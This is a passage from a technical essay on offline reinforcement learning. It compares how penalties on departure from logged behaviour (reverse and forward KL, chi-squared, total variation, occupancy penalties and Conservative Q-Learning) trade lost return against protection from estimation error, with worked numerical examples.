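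The preference can be much stronger when later penalties differ over many steps. Jhaveri and colleagues construct a three-state example with γ = 0.9 and a uniform reference policy. Both actions are optimal in the first state, yet the learned policy converges to always choosing one of them as alpha approaches zero. This does not lower the expected return, but it can change the variance of outcomes and removes a backup option that the logged data supported.

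### Penalising actions or occupancy

The penalties so far apply state by state, whereas Zhan and colleagues penalise occupancy. For KL divergence, the relation between the two is simple. *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2021) splits the occupancy penalty into two parts:

occupancy KL = KL between the state distributions + average KL between the action choices

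An occupancy penalty is therefore at least as large as the average state-by-state penalty, and it can be much larger. In the ten-decision task, the optimal policy's divergence from the logged behaviour is log 2, or 0.69, at each decision. By the tenth decision, the logged behaviour is still on course in only one case out of 512, while the optimal policy always is. The occupancy divergence, averaged over the ten steps, is 5.5 · log 2, or 3.81.

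With returns also averaged over the steps, "always right" has a better penalised score than copying the log only when alpha is below 0.144 under the state-by-state penalty, or below 0.026 under the occupancy penalty. Müller and Cayci note that earlier work on the occupancy version proved an exponential rate, but with an exponent no larger than Delta and no matching lower bound. Other occupancy penalties behave differently, and some strongly convex ones remove the cost entirely at a small positive alpha.

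The extra penalty can discourage a policy from entering states that the data lack, which a state-by-state penalty can fail to do. Zhan and colleagues give an example that starts in state A, where the data include two actions, L and R, that are equally good if later actions are optimal. L leads to a safe state B. R leads to a state C, where one action earns a reward and the other doesn't, but the data contain nothing about C. This could happen in a clinic if the follow-up records of everyone who received R were lost. Without a penalty, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm can choose R even with infinite data, and then has nothing to guide its choice in C. A penalty on the choice in A doesn't discourage R, because R is in the data, but an occupancy penalty does, because R takes the policy to a state that the data lack.

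Keeping action choices close to the log limits how far the states can drift, but the guarantee is weak. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, derives such a limit by adding up the possible drift at each step. *SAT* (2026), on training teams of language models, has a performance bound with the term 2γ/(1 − γ)² · A_max · √(KL/2), where A_max is the largest advantage and KL is the largest divergence in any state. At γ = 0.99 and a KL of only 0.01, this term is about 1,400 times A_max. No change of policy can lose more than 100 times A_max, so the bound guarantees nothing at these values.

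Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. The ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) can be computed from the two policies alone, but an occupancy ratio also depends on the dynamics. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises the square root of the chi-squared divergence between occupancies, and has to train a separate discriminator network to estimate the ratio. Zhan and colleagues avoid this step by having their algorithm learn the ratio directly.

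### Penalising values or only policy updates

The results above for state-by-state penalties concern BRAC's value penalty. In the version that penalises only the policy update, the final policy in each state is proportional to π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/alpha), where Q is that policy's unpenalised value. The linear bound alpha · K still holds because the same argument applies in each state.

The two versions can behave very differently at the same alpha. In the ten-decision task with alpha = 0.2, penalising only the update gives a policy that succeeds 92% of the time, with a cost of 0.08, compared with 0.87 when the value also includes future penalties. Leaving those penalties out raises the value of staying on course, so the policy gets the first decision right 99.1% of the time.

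Most of this advantage comes from a weaker penalty. The update-only policy has a summed KL divergence of 6.2 from the log, compared with 0.5 for the version that also penalises values. With alpha lowered to 0.106, the second version reaches the same return with a divergence of 6.1. It can never do worse in such a comparison, because the regularised optimum has the highest return of any policy with an equal or smaller summed divergence. A fair test would therefore compare the two versions at equal divergence, because the same alpha gives them penalties of different strength.

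Jhaveri and colleagues study a compromise that uses a smaller alpha for computing values than for choosing actions, for example its square. In the ten-decision task, choosing actions with an alpha of 0.2 and computing values with 0.04 gives a cost of 0.13. This version also treats ties differently. As both alphas fall to zero, it keeps every optimal action in each state, in the same proportions as in the log.

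Geist and colleagues analyse both placements for a penalty on departure from the previous training round's policy, where behaviour regularisation would use π_b. They prove that, for both placements and with exact computation, the average loss over n rounds falls at least as fast as 1/n, with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in front. No permanent loss remains, because the penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. The drawback in offline learning is that a policy can move far from the log in many small steps without ever incurring a large penalty.

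## How does the curvature of the penalty change the cost?

Under a reverse KL penalty, the cost drops suddenly as alpha falls but never reaches zero. Both features come from the shape of x log x, the function that reverse KL applies to the probability ratio x. Penalties with other shapes can make the cost fall in proportion to alpha, or reach zero while alpha is still positive.

### Strong convexity

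A function f is strongly convex with modulus m > 0 if subtracting m · x²/2 from it leaves a convex function. When f has a second derivative, this means that f''(x) is at least m at every ratio x. Melbourne (2020), in *Strongly Convex Divergences*, lists the modulus of many common divergences. Four of them matter here:

| Penalty | f(x) | Curvature f''(x) | At x = 1 | At x = 10 | At x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
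| Half chi-squared | (x − 1)²/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse KL | x log x | 1/x | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | −log x | 1/x² | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total variation | half the distance from x to 1 | 0 away from x = 1 | a kink | 0 | 0 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. Halving the chi-squared divergence gives it the same curvature at x = 1 as the two KL penalties, so these three penalties are nearly equal when the learned policy is close to the behaviour policy.

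The curvature of x log x approaches zero as the ratio x grows, so no positive modulus m works for all ratios. If the ratio never exceeds M, the modulus is 1/M for reverse KL and 1/M² for forward KL.

Reverse KL is nevertheless strongly convex as a function of the policy. A small change in π(a) changes the ratio x = π(a)/π_b(a) by that amount divided by π_b(a), so the curvature of the penalty with respect to π(a) is f''(x)/π_b(a). For reverse KL, the logged frequency π_b(a) cancels and the curvature is 1/π(a), which is at least 1. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper uses this strong convexity, measured with the total variation distance between policies, to show that matching the regularised optimum takes relatively little data.

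For half chi-squared, the curvature with respect to π(a) is 1/π_b(a), which is 10 for an action that makes up 10% of the log and 100 for one that makes up 1%. The curvature is therefore higher for actions that are rarer in the log, which is not the case for reverse KL. For forward KL, the curvature is π_b(a)/π(a)², which drops to π_b(a) when the policy always takes the action. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that any guarantee based on strong convexity may then depend on the smallest logged probability.

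### The penalty for always taking a rare action

Suppose a policy always takes an action that makes up a share p of the log. Its ratio is 1/p for that action and 0 for all the others, which gives these divergences:

| Penalty | Formula | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log(1/p) | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Half chi-squared | (1/p − 1)/2 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 49.5 | 499.5 |
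| Forward KL | unbounded | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Making the action ten times rarer adds 2.3 to reverse KL but multiplies half chi-squared by about ten. Every strongly convex penalty grows this steeply. Melbourne proves that a divergence with convexity modulus m is at least m/2 times the chi-squared divergence, which here equals m · (1/p − 1)/2. Reverse KL can grow more slowly only because its curvature approaches zero as the probability ratio grows.

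The penalty per unit of probability on an action missing from the log is the limit of f(x)/x as x grows. This limit is infinite for reverse KL and for every strongly convex f, but it is 1/2 for total variation and 0 for forward KL. Total variation and forward KL penalties therefore work offline only if the search is restricted to logged actions.

### The two-action example again

Take the earlier example, in which two actions have rewards 1 and 0 and the good one makes up 10% of the log. The costs are:

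| alpha | Reverse KL | Half chi-squared | Forward KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.68 | tie, anything from 0 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

For half chi-squared, let q be the learned policy's share of the good action and Delta the gap in reward. The penalised score, up to a constant, is

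q · Delta − alpha · (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = p + p(1 − p) · Delta/alpha

The share rises in a straight line as 1/alpha grows, and it reaches 1 at

alpha = p · Delta

In the example, this threshold is 0.1, and the cost is exactly zero at or below that strength. The same threshold holds with any number of actions, provided that Delta is the gap between the best action and the next best.

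For forward KL, Zhao and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the regularised optimum as alpha · π_b(a)/(λ − r(a)), where λ is a constant above the best reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. The cost is the sum of each inferior action's probability times its loss in reward, and is therefore always below alpha · (1 − p). At alpha = 0.1, this bound is 0.090 and the exact cost is 0.089, while the usual bound, alpha times the divergence of π*, is infinite.

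The forward KL cost also hardly depends on how rare the good action is. If one in a million logged actions were the good action, the cost at alpha = 0.1 would be 0.10 with forward KL and 0.98 with reverse KL.

With a total variation penalty, moving a unit of probability from the bad action to the good one gains Delta and adds alpha to the penalty. The policy therefore moves all of the bad action's probability if alpha is below Delta and none of it if alpha is above Delta, regardless of p.

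### Why some penalties remove bad actions

These different endings depend on the slope of f at a ratio of zero. For a smooth f in a single decision, the form that Zhan and colleagues use becomes

π*_alpha(a) = π_b(a) · max(0, g((r(a) − λ)/alpha))

where g is the inverse of the slope f', and λ again makes the probabilities add up to one. For half chi-squared, the slope at zero is −1, so a sufficiently bad action gets a probability of exactly zero. For both KL penalties, the slope at zero is minus infinity. Removing the last sliver of a bad action then raises the penalty faster than it raises the return, however small alpha is.

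Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* that an entropy penalty on a set of probabilities never recovers the original solution exactly. This is because the slope of entropy grows without bound as a policy approaches always taking one action.

Strong convexity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the cost to reach zero. Adding half chi-squared to reverse KL gives x log x + (x − 1)²/2, which is strongly convex at every ratio but has an infinite slope at zero, so its cost never reaches zero. Total variation isn't strongly convex, but its cost does reach zero.

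For any smooth f with a finite slope at zero, the threshold in a single decision is

alpha = Delta / (f'(1/p) − f'(0))

Strong convexity with modulus m makes the denominator at least m/p, so the threshold is at most p · Delta/m. With more curvature, alpha must be smaller for the cost to disappear.

In the clinic's choice between A and B, p is 0.2 and Delta is 0.1, so the half chi-squared threshold is alpha = 0.02. At that strength, the regularised optimum gives B every time under half chi-squared and 97% of the time under reverse KL. At alpha = 0.1, it gives B less often under half chi-squared (36%) than under reverse KL (40%). Neither penalty recovers the 0.10 lost because C is missing from the log.

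### Equal alphas are not equal protection

At alpha = 0.2, the learned policy takes the good action 94% of the time under reverse KL and 55% under half chi-squared. The reverse KL policy loses less return because it departs further from the log, but this also exposes it more to errors about a rarely logged action. The table of costs therefore doesn't show that reverse KL is better than half chi-squared at that strength, or that total variation is the best penalty.

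With two actions, the probability of the good action determines the whole policy. As alpha falls, all three smooth penalties raise that probability from 10% towards 100%, so they produce the same set of policies and differ only in which alpha produces each one. The probability reaches 95% at an alpha of 0.194 for reverse KL, 0.106 for half chi-squared and 0.056 for forward KL, and the cost is 0.05 in each case. Under total variation, the probability jumps from 10% to 100%, and it can take values in between only at the alpha where those policies tie.

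Even after this adjustment, an error in the estimated gap affects the policy differently under each penalty. If the learner uses those three strengths but estimates the gap at 0.5 instead of 1, it takes the good action 59% of the time under reverse KL, 52.5% under half chi-squared and 90% under forward KL. The forward KL policy depends mostly on which action looks better and much less on how much better it looks.

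### Two states with different coverage

The penalty's shape matters more when the same alpha is used in several states. Suppose two states are equally common and each has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. The good action makes up 10% of the logged actions in one state and 1% in the other.

| Penalty | Cost, 10% state | Cost, 1% state | Ratio for the good action, 10% state | Ratio for the good action, 1% state |
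|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, alpha = 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | 10 | 99.6 |
| Half chi-squared, alpha = 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Reverse KL, alpha = 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 8.2 | 29 |

At alpha = 0.1, the two penalties have almost the same effect in the first state and nearly opposite effects in the second. Rescaling alpha for one penalty cannot make them agree in both states. In the last row, reverse KL has a higher strength, chosen so that its average return matches that of half chi-squared. Reverse KL then loses some return in both states, while half chi-squared loses return only in the state with thin coverage.

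In return, the half chi-squared penalty limits the ratios more tightly. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no ratio can exceed 1 + 1/alpha, which is 11 at alpha = 0.1. The corresponding limit under reverse KL is exp(1/alpha), or about 22,000, and forward KL has no such limit at this strength. Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the theoretical advantages of strongly convex penalties mainly to this stronger penalty on poorly covered actions.

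Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much data there is. In a log of 1,000 visits to the second state, the good action appears only about ten times. In a log of a million visits it appears about 10,000 times, so its average reward is well established, but the half chi-squared penalty at alpha = 0.1 still loses 0.89.

Logs that combine several people's decisions can make this worse. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets* (Wang, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual f-divergence penalties can be too conservative when the behaviour policies differ widely in skill. It proposes a penalty function whose shape can adapt to the dataset.

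### Three actions at equal return

With three or more actions, the penalties differ even within one state. Suppose the best action has reward 1 and makes up 5% of the log, a middling one has reward 0.5 and makes up 45%, and the worst has reward 0 and makes up 50%. Copying the log returns 0.275. The table sets each alpha so that the regularised optimum returns exactly 0.70:

| Penalty | alpha | Best | Middling | Worst | Average ratio under the learned policy |
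|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 0.075 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.231 | 46% | 48% | 6% | 4.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.329 | 56% | 28% | 16% | 6.5 |

All three policies lose 0.30 against the optimum, but in different ways. The half chi-squared policy drops the worst action and relies on the well-covered middling one. The forward KL policy keeps a good deal of probability on the worst action and makes up for it by taking the rare best action more often.

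The average ratio in the last column equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. If the learner estimates each action's reward by its average in the log, and all rewards are equally noisy, the sampling variance of a fixed policy's estimated return is proportional to this average ratio. Among all policies that return 0.70, the half chi-squared penalty selects the one with the smallest variance. The policy that forward KL selects at the same return has about 60% more variance.

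*Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows a similar pattern over repeated policy updates that start from a uniform policy. It uses the alpha-divergences, a family whose parameter sets the penalty's shape, not its strength. When the parameter is above 1, bad actions get zero probability, and at very large values the policy eliminates them one at a time while treating the rest equally. At 1 or below, every action remains possible. Large negative values put most of the probability on the best action and spread the remainder evenly. When the penalty's shape eliminates actions, the policy can take many updates to choose between the last two. It settles faster when the parameter is below 1.

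### Exact recovery in sequences of decisions

Zhan and colleagues prove that the cost can also be zero at a positive alpha over a sequence of decisions. They penalise occupancies using a strongly convex f whose slope is continuous everywhere, including at zero. Under their Proposition 1, an occupancy that is optimal without regularisation stays exactly optimal for every alpha up to some positive threshold. If several occupancies are optimal without regularisation, the one with the smallest penalty stays optimal.

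This happens because the occupancies that policies can produce form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and the return is a linear function on it. If a single corner is optimal, moving away from it loses return in proportion to the distance moved. The move also reduces the penalty, but only at a finite rate because f has a finite slope. Once alpha is small enough, the lost return outweighs the reduction in every direction, so the optimum stays at the corner.

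In the two-action example, moving a small probability ε from the good action to the bad one loses ε · Delta in return and reduces half chi-squared by about ε/p. The move is not worthwhile if alpha/p is at most Delta, so the threshold for alpha is again p · Delta.

Zhan and colleagues' proof follows a 1979 result by Mangasarian and Meyer on linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints. It minimises the divergence while requiring the return to stay at its maximum. The multiplier on that requirement measures how fast the divergence would fall per unit of return given up, and the threshold is one divided by the multiplier. In the example, the multiplier is 10 and the threshold is 0.1. If the multiplier is zero, as it is when the behaviour policy is already optimal, the penalty does not reduce the return at any strength.

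Below the threshold, the algorithm learns an exactly optimal policy, but the value function it learns alongside the policy still gives biased estimates of return. Zhan and colleagues bound this bias by a constant times alpha.

### How small the threshold can be

González-Sanz and Nutz (2024), in *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs*, derive the exact threshold for quadratic penalties. They also show that, as 1/alpha grows, the cost follows a series of straight segments and then stays at zero. For a half chi-squared penalty on occupancies, their formula becomes

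threshold = smallest value of [J(π*) − J(π)] / Σ d*(s, a) · (d*(s, a) − d_π(s, a)) / d_D(s, a)

Here d* and d_π are the occupancies of π* and π, d_D is each state-action pair's share of the data, and J is the return, averaged in the same way as the occupancies. The minimum runs over suboptimal deterministic policies for which the denominator is positive.

The threshold can be very small. In the earlier task of ten decisions, where the logged decisions are right half the time and only a perfect run earns a reward, the formula gives 1/2046, or about 0.0005, with returns and occupancies averaged over the ten steps. The policy that determines this threshold makes a wrong first decision, and so avoids the penalty for staying in states that are rare in the log. Each additional decision roughly halves the threshold.

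Working backwards from the last decision shows that a half chi-squared penalty applied state by state loses no return in this task for any alpha up to 0.154. A state-by-state reverse KL penalty already loses half the return at alpha = 0.144. This advantage depends on the logged actions being correct half the time, which makes the penalty for each correct decision 0.50 under half chi-squared and 0.69 under reverse KL. If the logged actions were correct only 10% of the time, half chi-squared would be the larger penalty, at 4.50 against 2.30.

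Near-ties also make the threshold small. In the earlier example of 101 equally common treatments with recovery rates from 0 to 1, the action gap is 0.01 and the half chi-squared threshold is about 0.0001. Above that threshold, the cost falls roughly with the square root of alpha, from 0.145 at alpha = 0.1 to 0.042 at alpha = 0.01. Under reverse KL, the costs are 0.095 and 0.006. So although the half chi-squared cost eventually reaches zero, it can be higher than the reverse KL cost at strengths a practitioner might use. González-Sanz and Nutz note that exact recovery does not occur in the continuous version of the transport problems they study.

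### Why the threshold is unknown in practice

Friedlander and colleagues note that finding the threshold requires solving the unpenalised problem first. The formula of González-Sanz and Nutz contains the optimal solution and compares it with every suboptimal corner. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, and there are about 3.5 billion of these with three actions in each of 20 states. An offline learner also lacks the true rewards and transition probabilities, so it could not evaluate the formula even with unlimited computing power.

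González-Sanz and Nutz also give a simpler lower bound on the threshold, which depends only on the size of the polytope and the gap in return between the best and next-best corners. In the two-action example, it guarantees exact recovery up to alpha = 0.095, close to the true threshold of 0.1. But if the log also contains a useless treatment given once in 10,000 visits, the bound falls to about 0.0001, while the true threshold stays at 0.1. Friedlander and colleagues show that the bound can be loose on average too. For random objectives over an n-dimensional cube, it guarantees an expected threshold of order 1/n², while the true order is 1/n.

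A practitioner could instead lower alpha until the learned policy stops changing, but this finds the threshold for the estimated rewards. Below that threshold, the penalty no longer affects the learned policy. In the two-action example with alpha = 0.1, an estimated gap of 1 is enough to make the policy always take the rare action, even if the estimate is a fluke and the action is worse. The penalty still offers some protection for rarer actions. For an action in 1% of the log, the estimated gap would have to reach 10, which is impossible with rewards between 0 and 1.

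Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, identify a further problem for methods that learn occupancy ratios from data. They construct a contextual bandit in which a penalty weight alpha small enough to control the penalty's bias is too small to keep the learned ratios consistent with valid probabilities in important states.

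## What protection does the penalty buy when the data are limited?

A behaviour penalty is worth using only if the losses it causes are smaller than the losses from estimation error that it prevents. The losses from estimation error can be much larger than the errors themselves, because a learner that maximises estimated value tends to select overestimates, and value learning over many steps then spreads the errors to other states.

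### How small errors grow

Under distribution shift, the learned policy takes different actions from those in the log. This is a problem because value estimates can be accurate on average over the log but badly wrong for the action the policy prefers.

Suppose a state has two equally good actions. The estimate of each action's value is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the other. Neither estimate is biased, but the larger is too high three times out of four. A learner that takes the maximum therefore overestimates the state's value by 0.05 on average. This bias grows with more actions or fewer records of each.

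Methods such as Q-learning then build on the result by bootstrapping, which sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If every state has the same bias of 0.05, the biases add up to 0.05/(1 − γ) along a path, or 5 at γ = 0.99. If only one thinly logged region has the bias, the learner may give up almost 5 units of real return to go there. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) makes the same argument for neural networks, whose errors can average zero at first and still turn into consistent overestimation.

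Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a learner assigns to unfamiliar state-action pairs. The error can arise because the log contains nothing similar to the action, or too few records to show where the action leads. Training also weights each pair by its frequency in the log, so a network can fit rare actions badly even when it has data on them.

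Their experiments used DDPG, then a standard algorithm for continuous control, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same growing log, but only one chose the actions. The other performed much worse in every trial. Another agent was trained on a million steps by a trained expert. It soon began to select actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Training on a third log, with a million steps of deliberately noisy and varied behaviour, did not solve the problem either.

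An agent that can act would try an overestimated action, see the poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar failures on Atari games. When trained on logs from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and those with stable value estimates performed best.

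### Fifty actions tried once

For a single decision, we can calculate how much a penalty helps. Suppose a log has 1,050 records of successes and failures. Two actions appear 500 times each, one with a success rate of 0.7 and the other with a rate of 0.5. Fifty more actions appear once each. Their true success rate is 0.3, and 15 of them happen to succeed on their only trial. With 500 records, the standard error is about 0.02, so we can treat the estimates for the first two actions as exact.

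Without a penalty, the learner picks one of the 15 actions with a perfect record. Its true success rate is 0.3, so the shortfall is 0.40. This failure was almost certain, since the chance that none of the fifty would succeed was about one in 56 million.

The table shows the effect of a reverse KL penalty:

| alpha | Share of the 0.7 action | Share of the 15 lucky actions | Regularisation cost | Estimation error | Total shortfall |
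|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 35% | 0.024 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 6% | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0.085 |
| 0.4 | 59% | 4% | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.090 |
| Copy the log | 48% | 1% | 0.114 | 0 | 0.114 |

At alpha = 0.25, the learner loses 0.067 to regularisation, but the penalty removes nearly all of the 0.40 estimation error. At alpha = 0.1, the penalty is too weak, and the learner does worse than if it had copied the log.

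In the log, the best action outnumbers the 15 lucky ones by 500 to 15. The lucky actions' estimated values are 0.3 higher, which multiplies their odds against the best action by exp(0.3/alpha). Together, they become more likely than the best action when alpha falls below 0.086.

At alpha = 0.25, most of the shortfall (0.058 of 0.085) comes from the policy choosing the 0.5 action 29% of the time. This part is not due to chance, because the log has ample evidence that the action is worse. The penalty still pulls the policy towards that action because it depends only on how often the action appears in the log.

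A penalty also reduces the error that bootstrapping passes on. With a KL penalty, the estimated value of the state is alpha · log Σ π_b(a) · exp(r(a)/alpha), which acts as a soft maximum. In this example, sampling error raises the ordinary maximum by 0.30, from 0.70 to 1.00, but raises the soft maximum by only 0.042 at alpha = 0.1 and 0.014 at alpha = 0.25. *Extreme Q-Learning* proves that a soft maximum of unbiased estimates is still too high on average, and gives an upper bound on the bias that shrinks as alpha grows.

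Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why overestimates are so much more harmful than underestimates. Let Ĵ(π) be the estimated return of a policy and π̂ the policy with the highest estimate. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min over π of [J(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + max over π of [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

The minimum is small if at least one good policy has a fair estimate, but the maximum is small only if no policy's estimated return is much higher than its true return. Without a penalty, the minimum in the example is 0.70 − 1.00 = −0.30 and the maximum is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. Their sum, 0.40, is the return that the learner loses.

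### The penalty as an adversary

The KL penalty covers the reward errors that an imaginary, restricted adversary could introduce. The adversary sees the policy π and then lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) raises the reward. Its only restriction is that the average of exp(Δ(a)/alpha) under π_b can be at most 1. The most it can reduce the policy's expected reward is then exactly alpha · KL(π‖π_b).

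The proof uses the score formula for a single decision, with Δ in place of the reward. That formula gives

Σ π(a) · Δ(a) − alpha · KL(π‖π_b) ≤ alpha · log Σ π_b(a) · exp(Δ(a)/alpha)

The restriction makes the right-hand side zero or less, so the expected reduction cannot exceed the penalty. The two are equal when the adversary chooses Δ(a) = alpha · log(π(a)/π_b(a)), which lowers the rewards of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the logged data and raises the rewards of those it takes less often.

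In the 52-action example at alpha = 0.25, the adversary changes every action's reward to 0.625. It lowers the rewards of the lucky actions from 1 and the best action from 0.70, and raises those of the 0.5 action and the 35 unlucky ones. The policy then cannot gain by changing. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that this indifference holds for the regularised optimum under a KL penalty. They also derive the restriction on the adversary for a wider family of divergences, and for sequences of decisions, where it applies in each state separately.

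Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove more generally that, for convex penalties on occupancy, the regularised optimum is also optimal without the penalty for some worst-case reward function. The adversary that chooses this function is penalised for changing the rewards instead of facing a fixed limit. With entropy regularisation, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of a reward reduction.

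If the true rewards equal the estimated rewards minus some reduction within the adversary's limit, the policy's true return is guaranteed to be at least its estimated penalised score. That score is 0.681 at alpha = 0.1, 0.625 at alpha = 0.25 and 0.611 at alpha = 0.4. With a stronger penalty, the guarantee covers larger reductions, but the guaranteed return is lower.

Ordinary sampling errors can exceed the limit, however. The policy at alpha = 0.25 has a true return of 0.615, slightly below the guaranteed 0.625. The log overestimates the lucky actions by 0.7 and underestimates the unlucky ones by 0.3, so the average of exp(Δ/alpha) is 1.20, above the limit of 1. No other alpha would bring these errors within the limit, because the average exponential can be at most 1 only if the average reduction is below zero or every reduction is zero. Nonzero errors that cancel out over the log therefore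 always exceed the limit.

The same algebra gives a guarantee that covers any error:

true return ≥ estimated penalised score − alpha · log(average of exp(Δ/alpha) under π_b)

At alpha = 0.25 the correction is 0.045, which lowers the guaranteed return to 0.580. But the learner does not know the errors, so it needs a bound on them that accounts for the number of records. The KL penalty does not contain this information. The guarantee also does not establish how close the policy is to the unregularised optimum, and it covers errors in rewards, not errors in predicting where actions lead.

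Learning values with a neural network can weaken the protection further. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, prove that value estimates can keep rising from round to round even when every policy update stays within a fixed KL divergence of the log. Training fits the network to logged actions, but the policy's estimated value depends on how the network generalises to the policy's actions. If the estimates rise steeply from the logged actions to the policy's, a small change in the policy can produce a large jump in estimated value. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by also penalising steep slopes in the value function.

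### Conservative Q-Learning

Another approach is to make the value estimates themselves cautious. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a term to the usual training objective that lowers the values of actions the policy prefers and raises those of logged actions. Let T(a) be the usual target for an action, its reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. In each state, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) chooses the values Q(a) that minimise

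alpha · [Σ π(a) · Q(a) − Σ π_b(a) · Q(a)] + ½ · Σ π_b(a) · (Q(a) − T(a))²

If the learner stores values in a table, it can adjust each one separately. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

alpha · (π(a) − π_b(a)) + π_b(a) · (Q(a) − T(a)) = 0

and therefore

Q(a) = T(a) − alpha · (π(a)/π_b(a) − 1)

An action that the policy takes ten times as often as the log does loses 9 · alpha. One that it takes half as often gains 0.5 · alpha. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the reduction is

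alpha · Σ π(a) · (π(a)/π_b(a) − 1) = alpha · Σ (π(a) − π_b(a))²/π_b(a)

The two sums are equal because each simplifies to Σ π(a)²/π_b(a) − 1. *Extreme Q-Learning* points out that the sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence. Kumar and colleagues had derived the same expression without naming it.

For problems with many steps, Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximises estimated return minus alpha times this divergence at every step. In tabular form, CQL is therefore behaviour regularisation with a chi-squared value penalty, and it has a regularisation cost. CQL uses the full chi-squared divergence, so its alpha has the same effect as an alpha twice as large on a half chi-squared penalty. In the earlier example where the good action makes up 10% of the log, CQL at alpha = 0.1 loses 0.45 of return even with unlimited data. The cost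 is zero only when alpha is 0.05 or below.

CQL is easier to apply because it needs only samples from the log, not a model of the behaviour policy. Its main practical version replaces π in the objective with a softmax of the current values, so the chi-squared form is exact only when the policy matches that softmax.

Two papers disagree about whether chi-squared or KL regularisation protects better. *Extreme Q-Learning* argues for KL because it keeps the policy near the most common logged actions, which makes the policy less sensitive to random ones. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) favours chi-squared and proves a lower bound against KL regularisation in offline learning.

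The 52-action example favours chi-squared. Under the CQL penalty at alpha = 0.05, the policy takes the best action 93% of the time and a lucky one 7% of the time, and never takes the 0.5 action. The shortfall is 0.028, whereas under KL no alpha brings it below 0.084. But all the rare actions here are bad. When a rare action is truly the best, the same steep penalty can keep the policy from using it.

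### What CQL guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove a safe-improvement theorem, which limits how far the learned policy π̂ can fall below the behaviour policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ

For a single decision with |A| actions and n records, their formula reduces to

ζ = 2 · C_r · √(|A|/n) · √(D + 1) − [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_b)]

where D is the chi-squared divergence of π̂ from the log, and C_r depends on the noise in the rewards and the chosen confidence level. The first term allows for sampling error, which grows as the policy departs from the log. The bracket is the improvement that the learner estimates from its data. It is at least alpha · D, because copying the log incurs no penalty. When ζ is negative, the theorem certifies a real improvement.

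Over a sequence of decisions, the sampling term becomes an average over the states that π̂ visits in a model built from the log. C_r becomes C_r/(1 − γ) + γ · r_max · C_T/(1 − γ)², where C_T measures the uncertainty about transitions. The allowance for error can therefore grow with the square of the horizon.

The bound is very conservative. In the 52-action example, the sampling term is at least 0.445 even with an optimistic C_r of 1. The estimated improvement cannot exceed 0.414, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement for any policy, although CQL at alpha = 0.05 raises the return from 0.586 to 0.672. With accurate estimates and the same proportions of each action, the log would need about 35,000 records before the theorem guaranteed an improvement at that alpha. That guarantee would still be relative to the behaviour policy, not the best available policy.

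CQL is also conservative about the policy's average value, not the value of each action. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can backfire when a log consists mostly of bad actions. If the policy has found a rare good action and takes it more often than the log does, CQL lowers that action's value. It also raises the values of common bad actions that the policy has begun to avoid.

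Mao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary policy iteration and CQL in a small maze, using 10,000 steps of random behaviour from which they had deleted all moves to the right from one corner region. Policy iteration greatly overestimated the values and performed poorly. CQL avoided the overestimation but failed to converge and also performed poorly. Their method found the best policy that used only logged actions.

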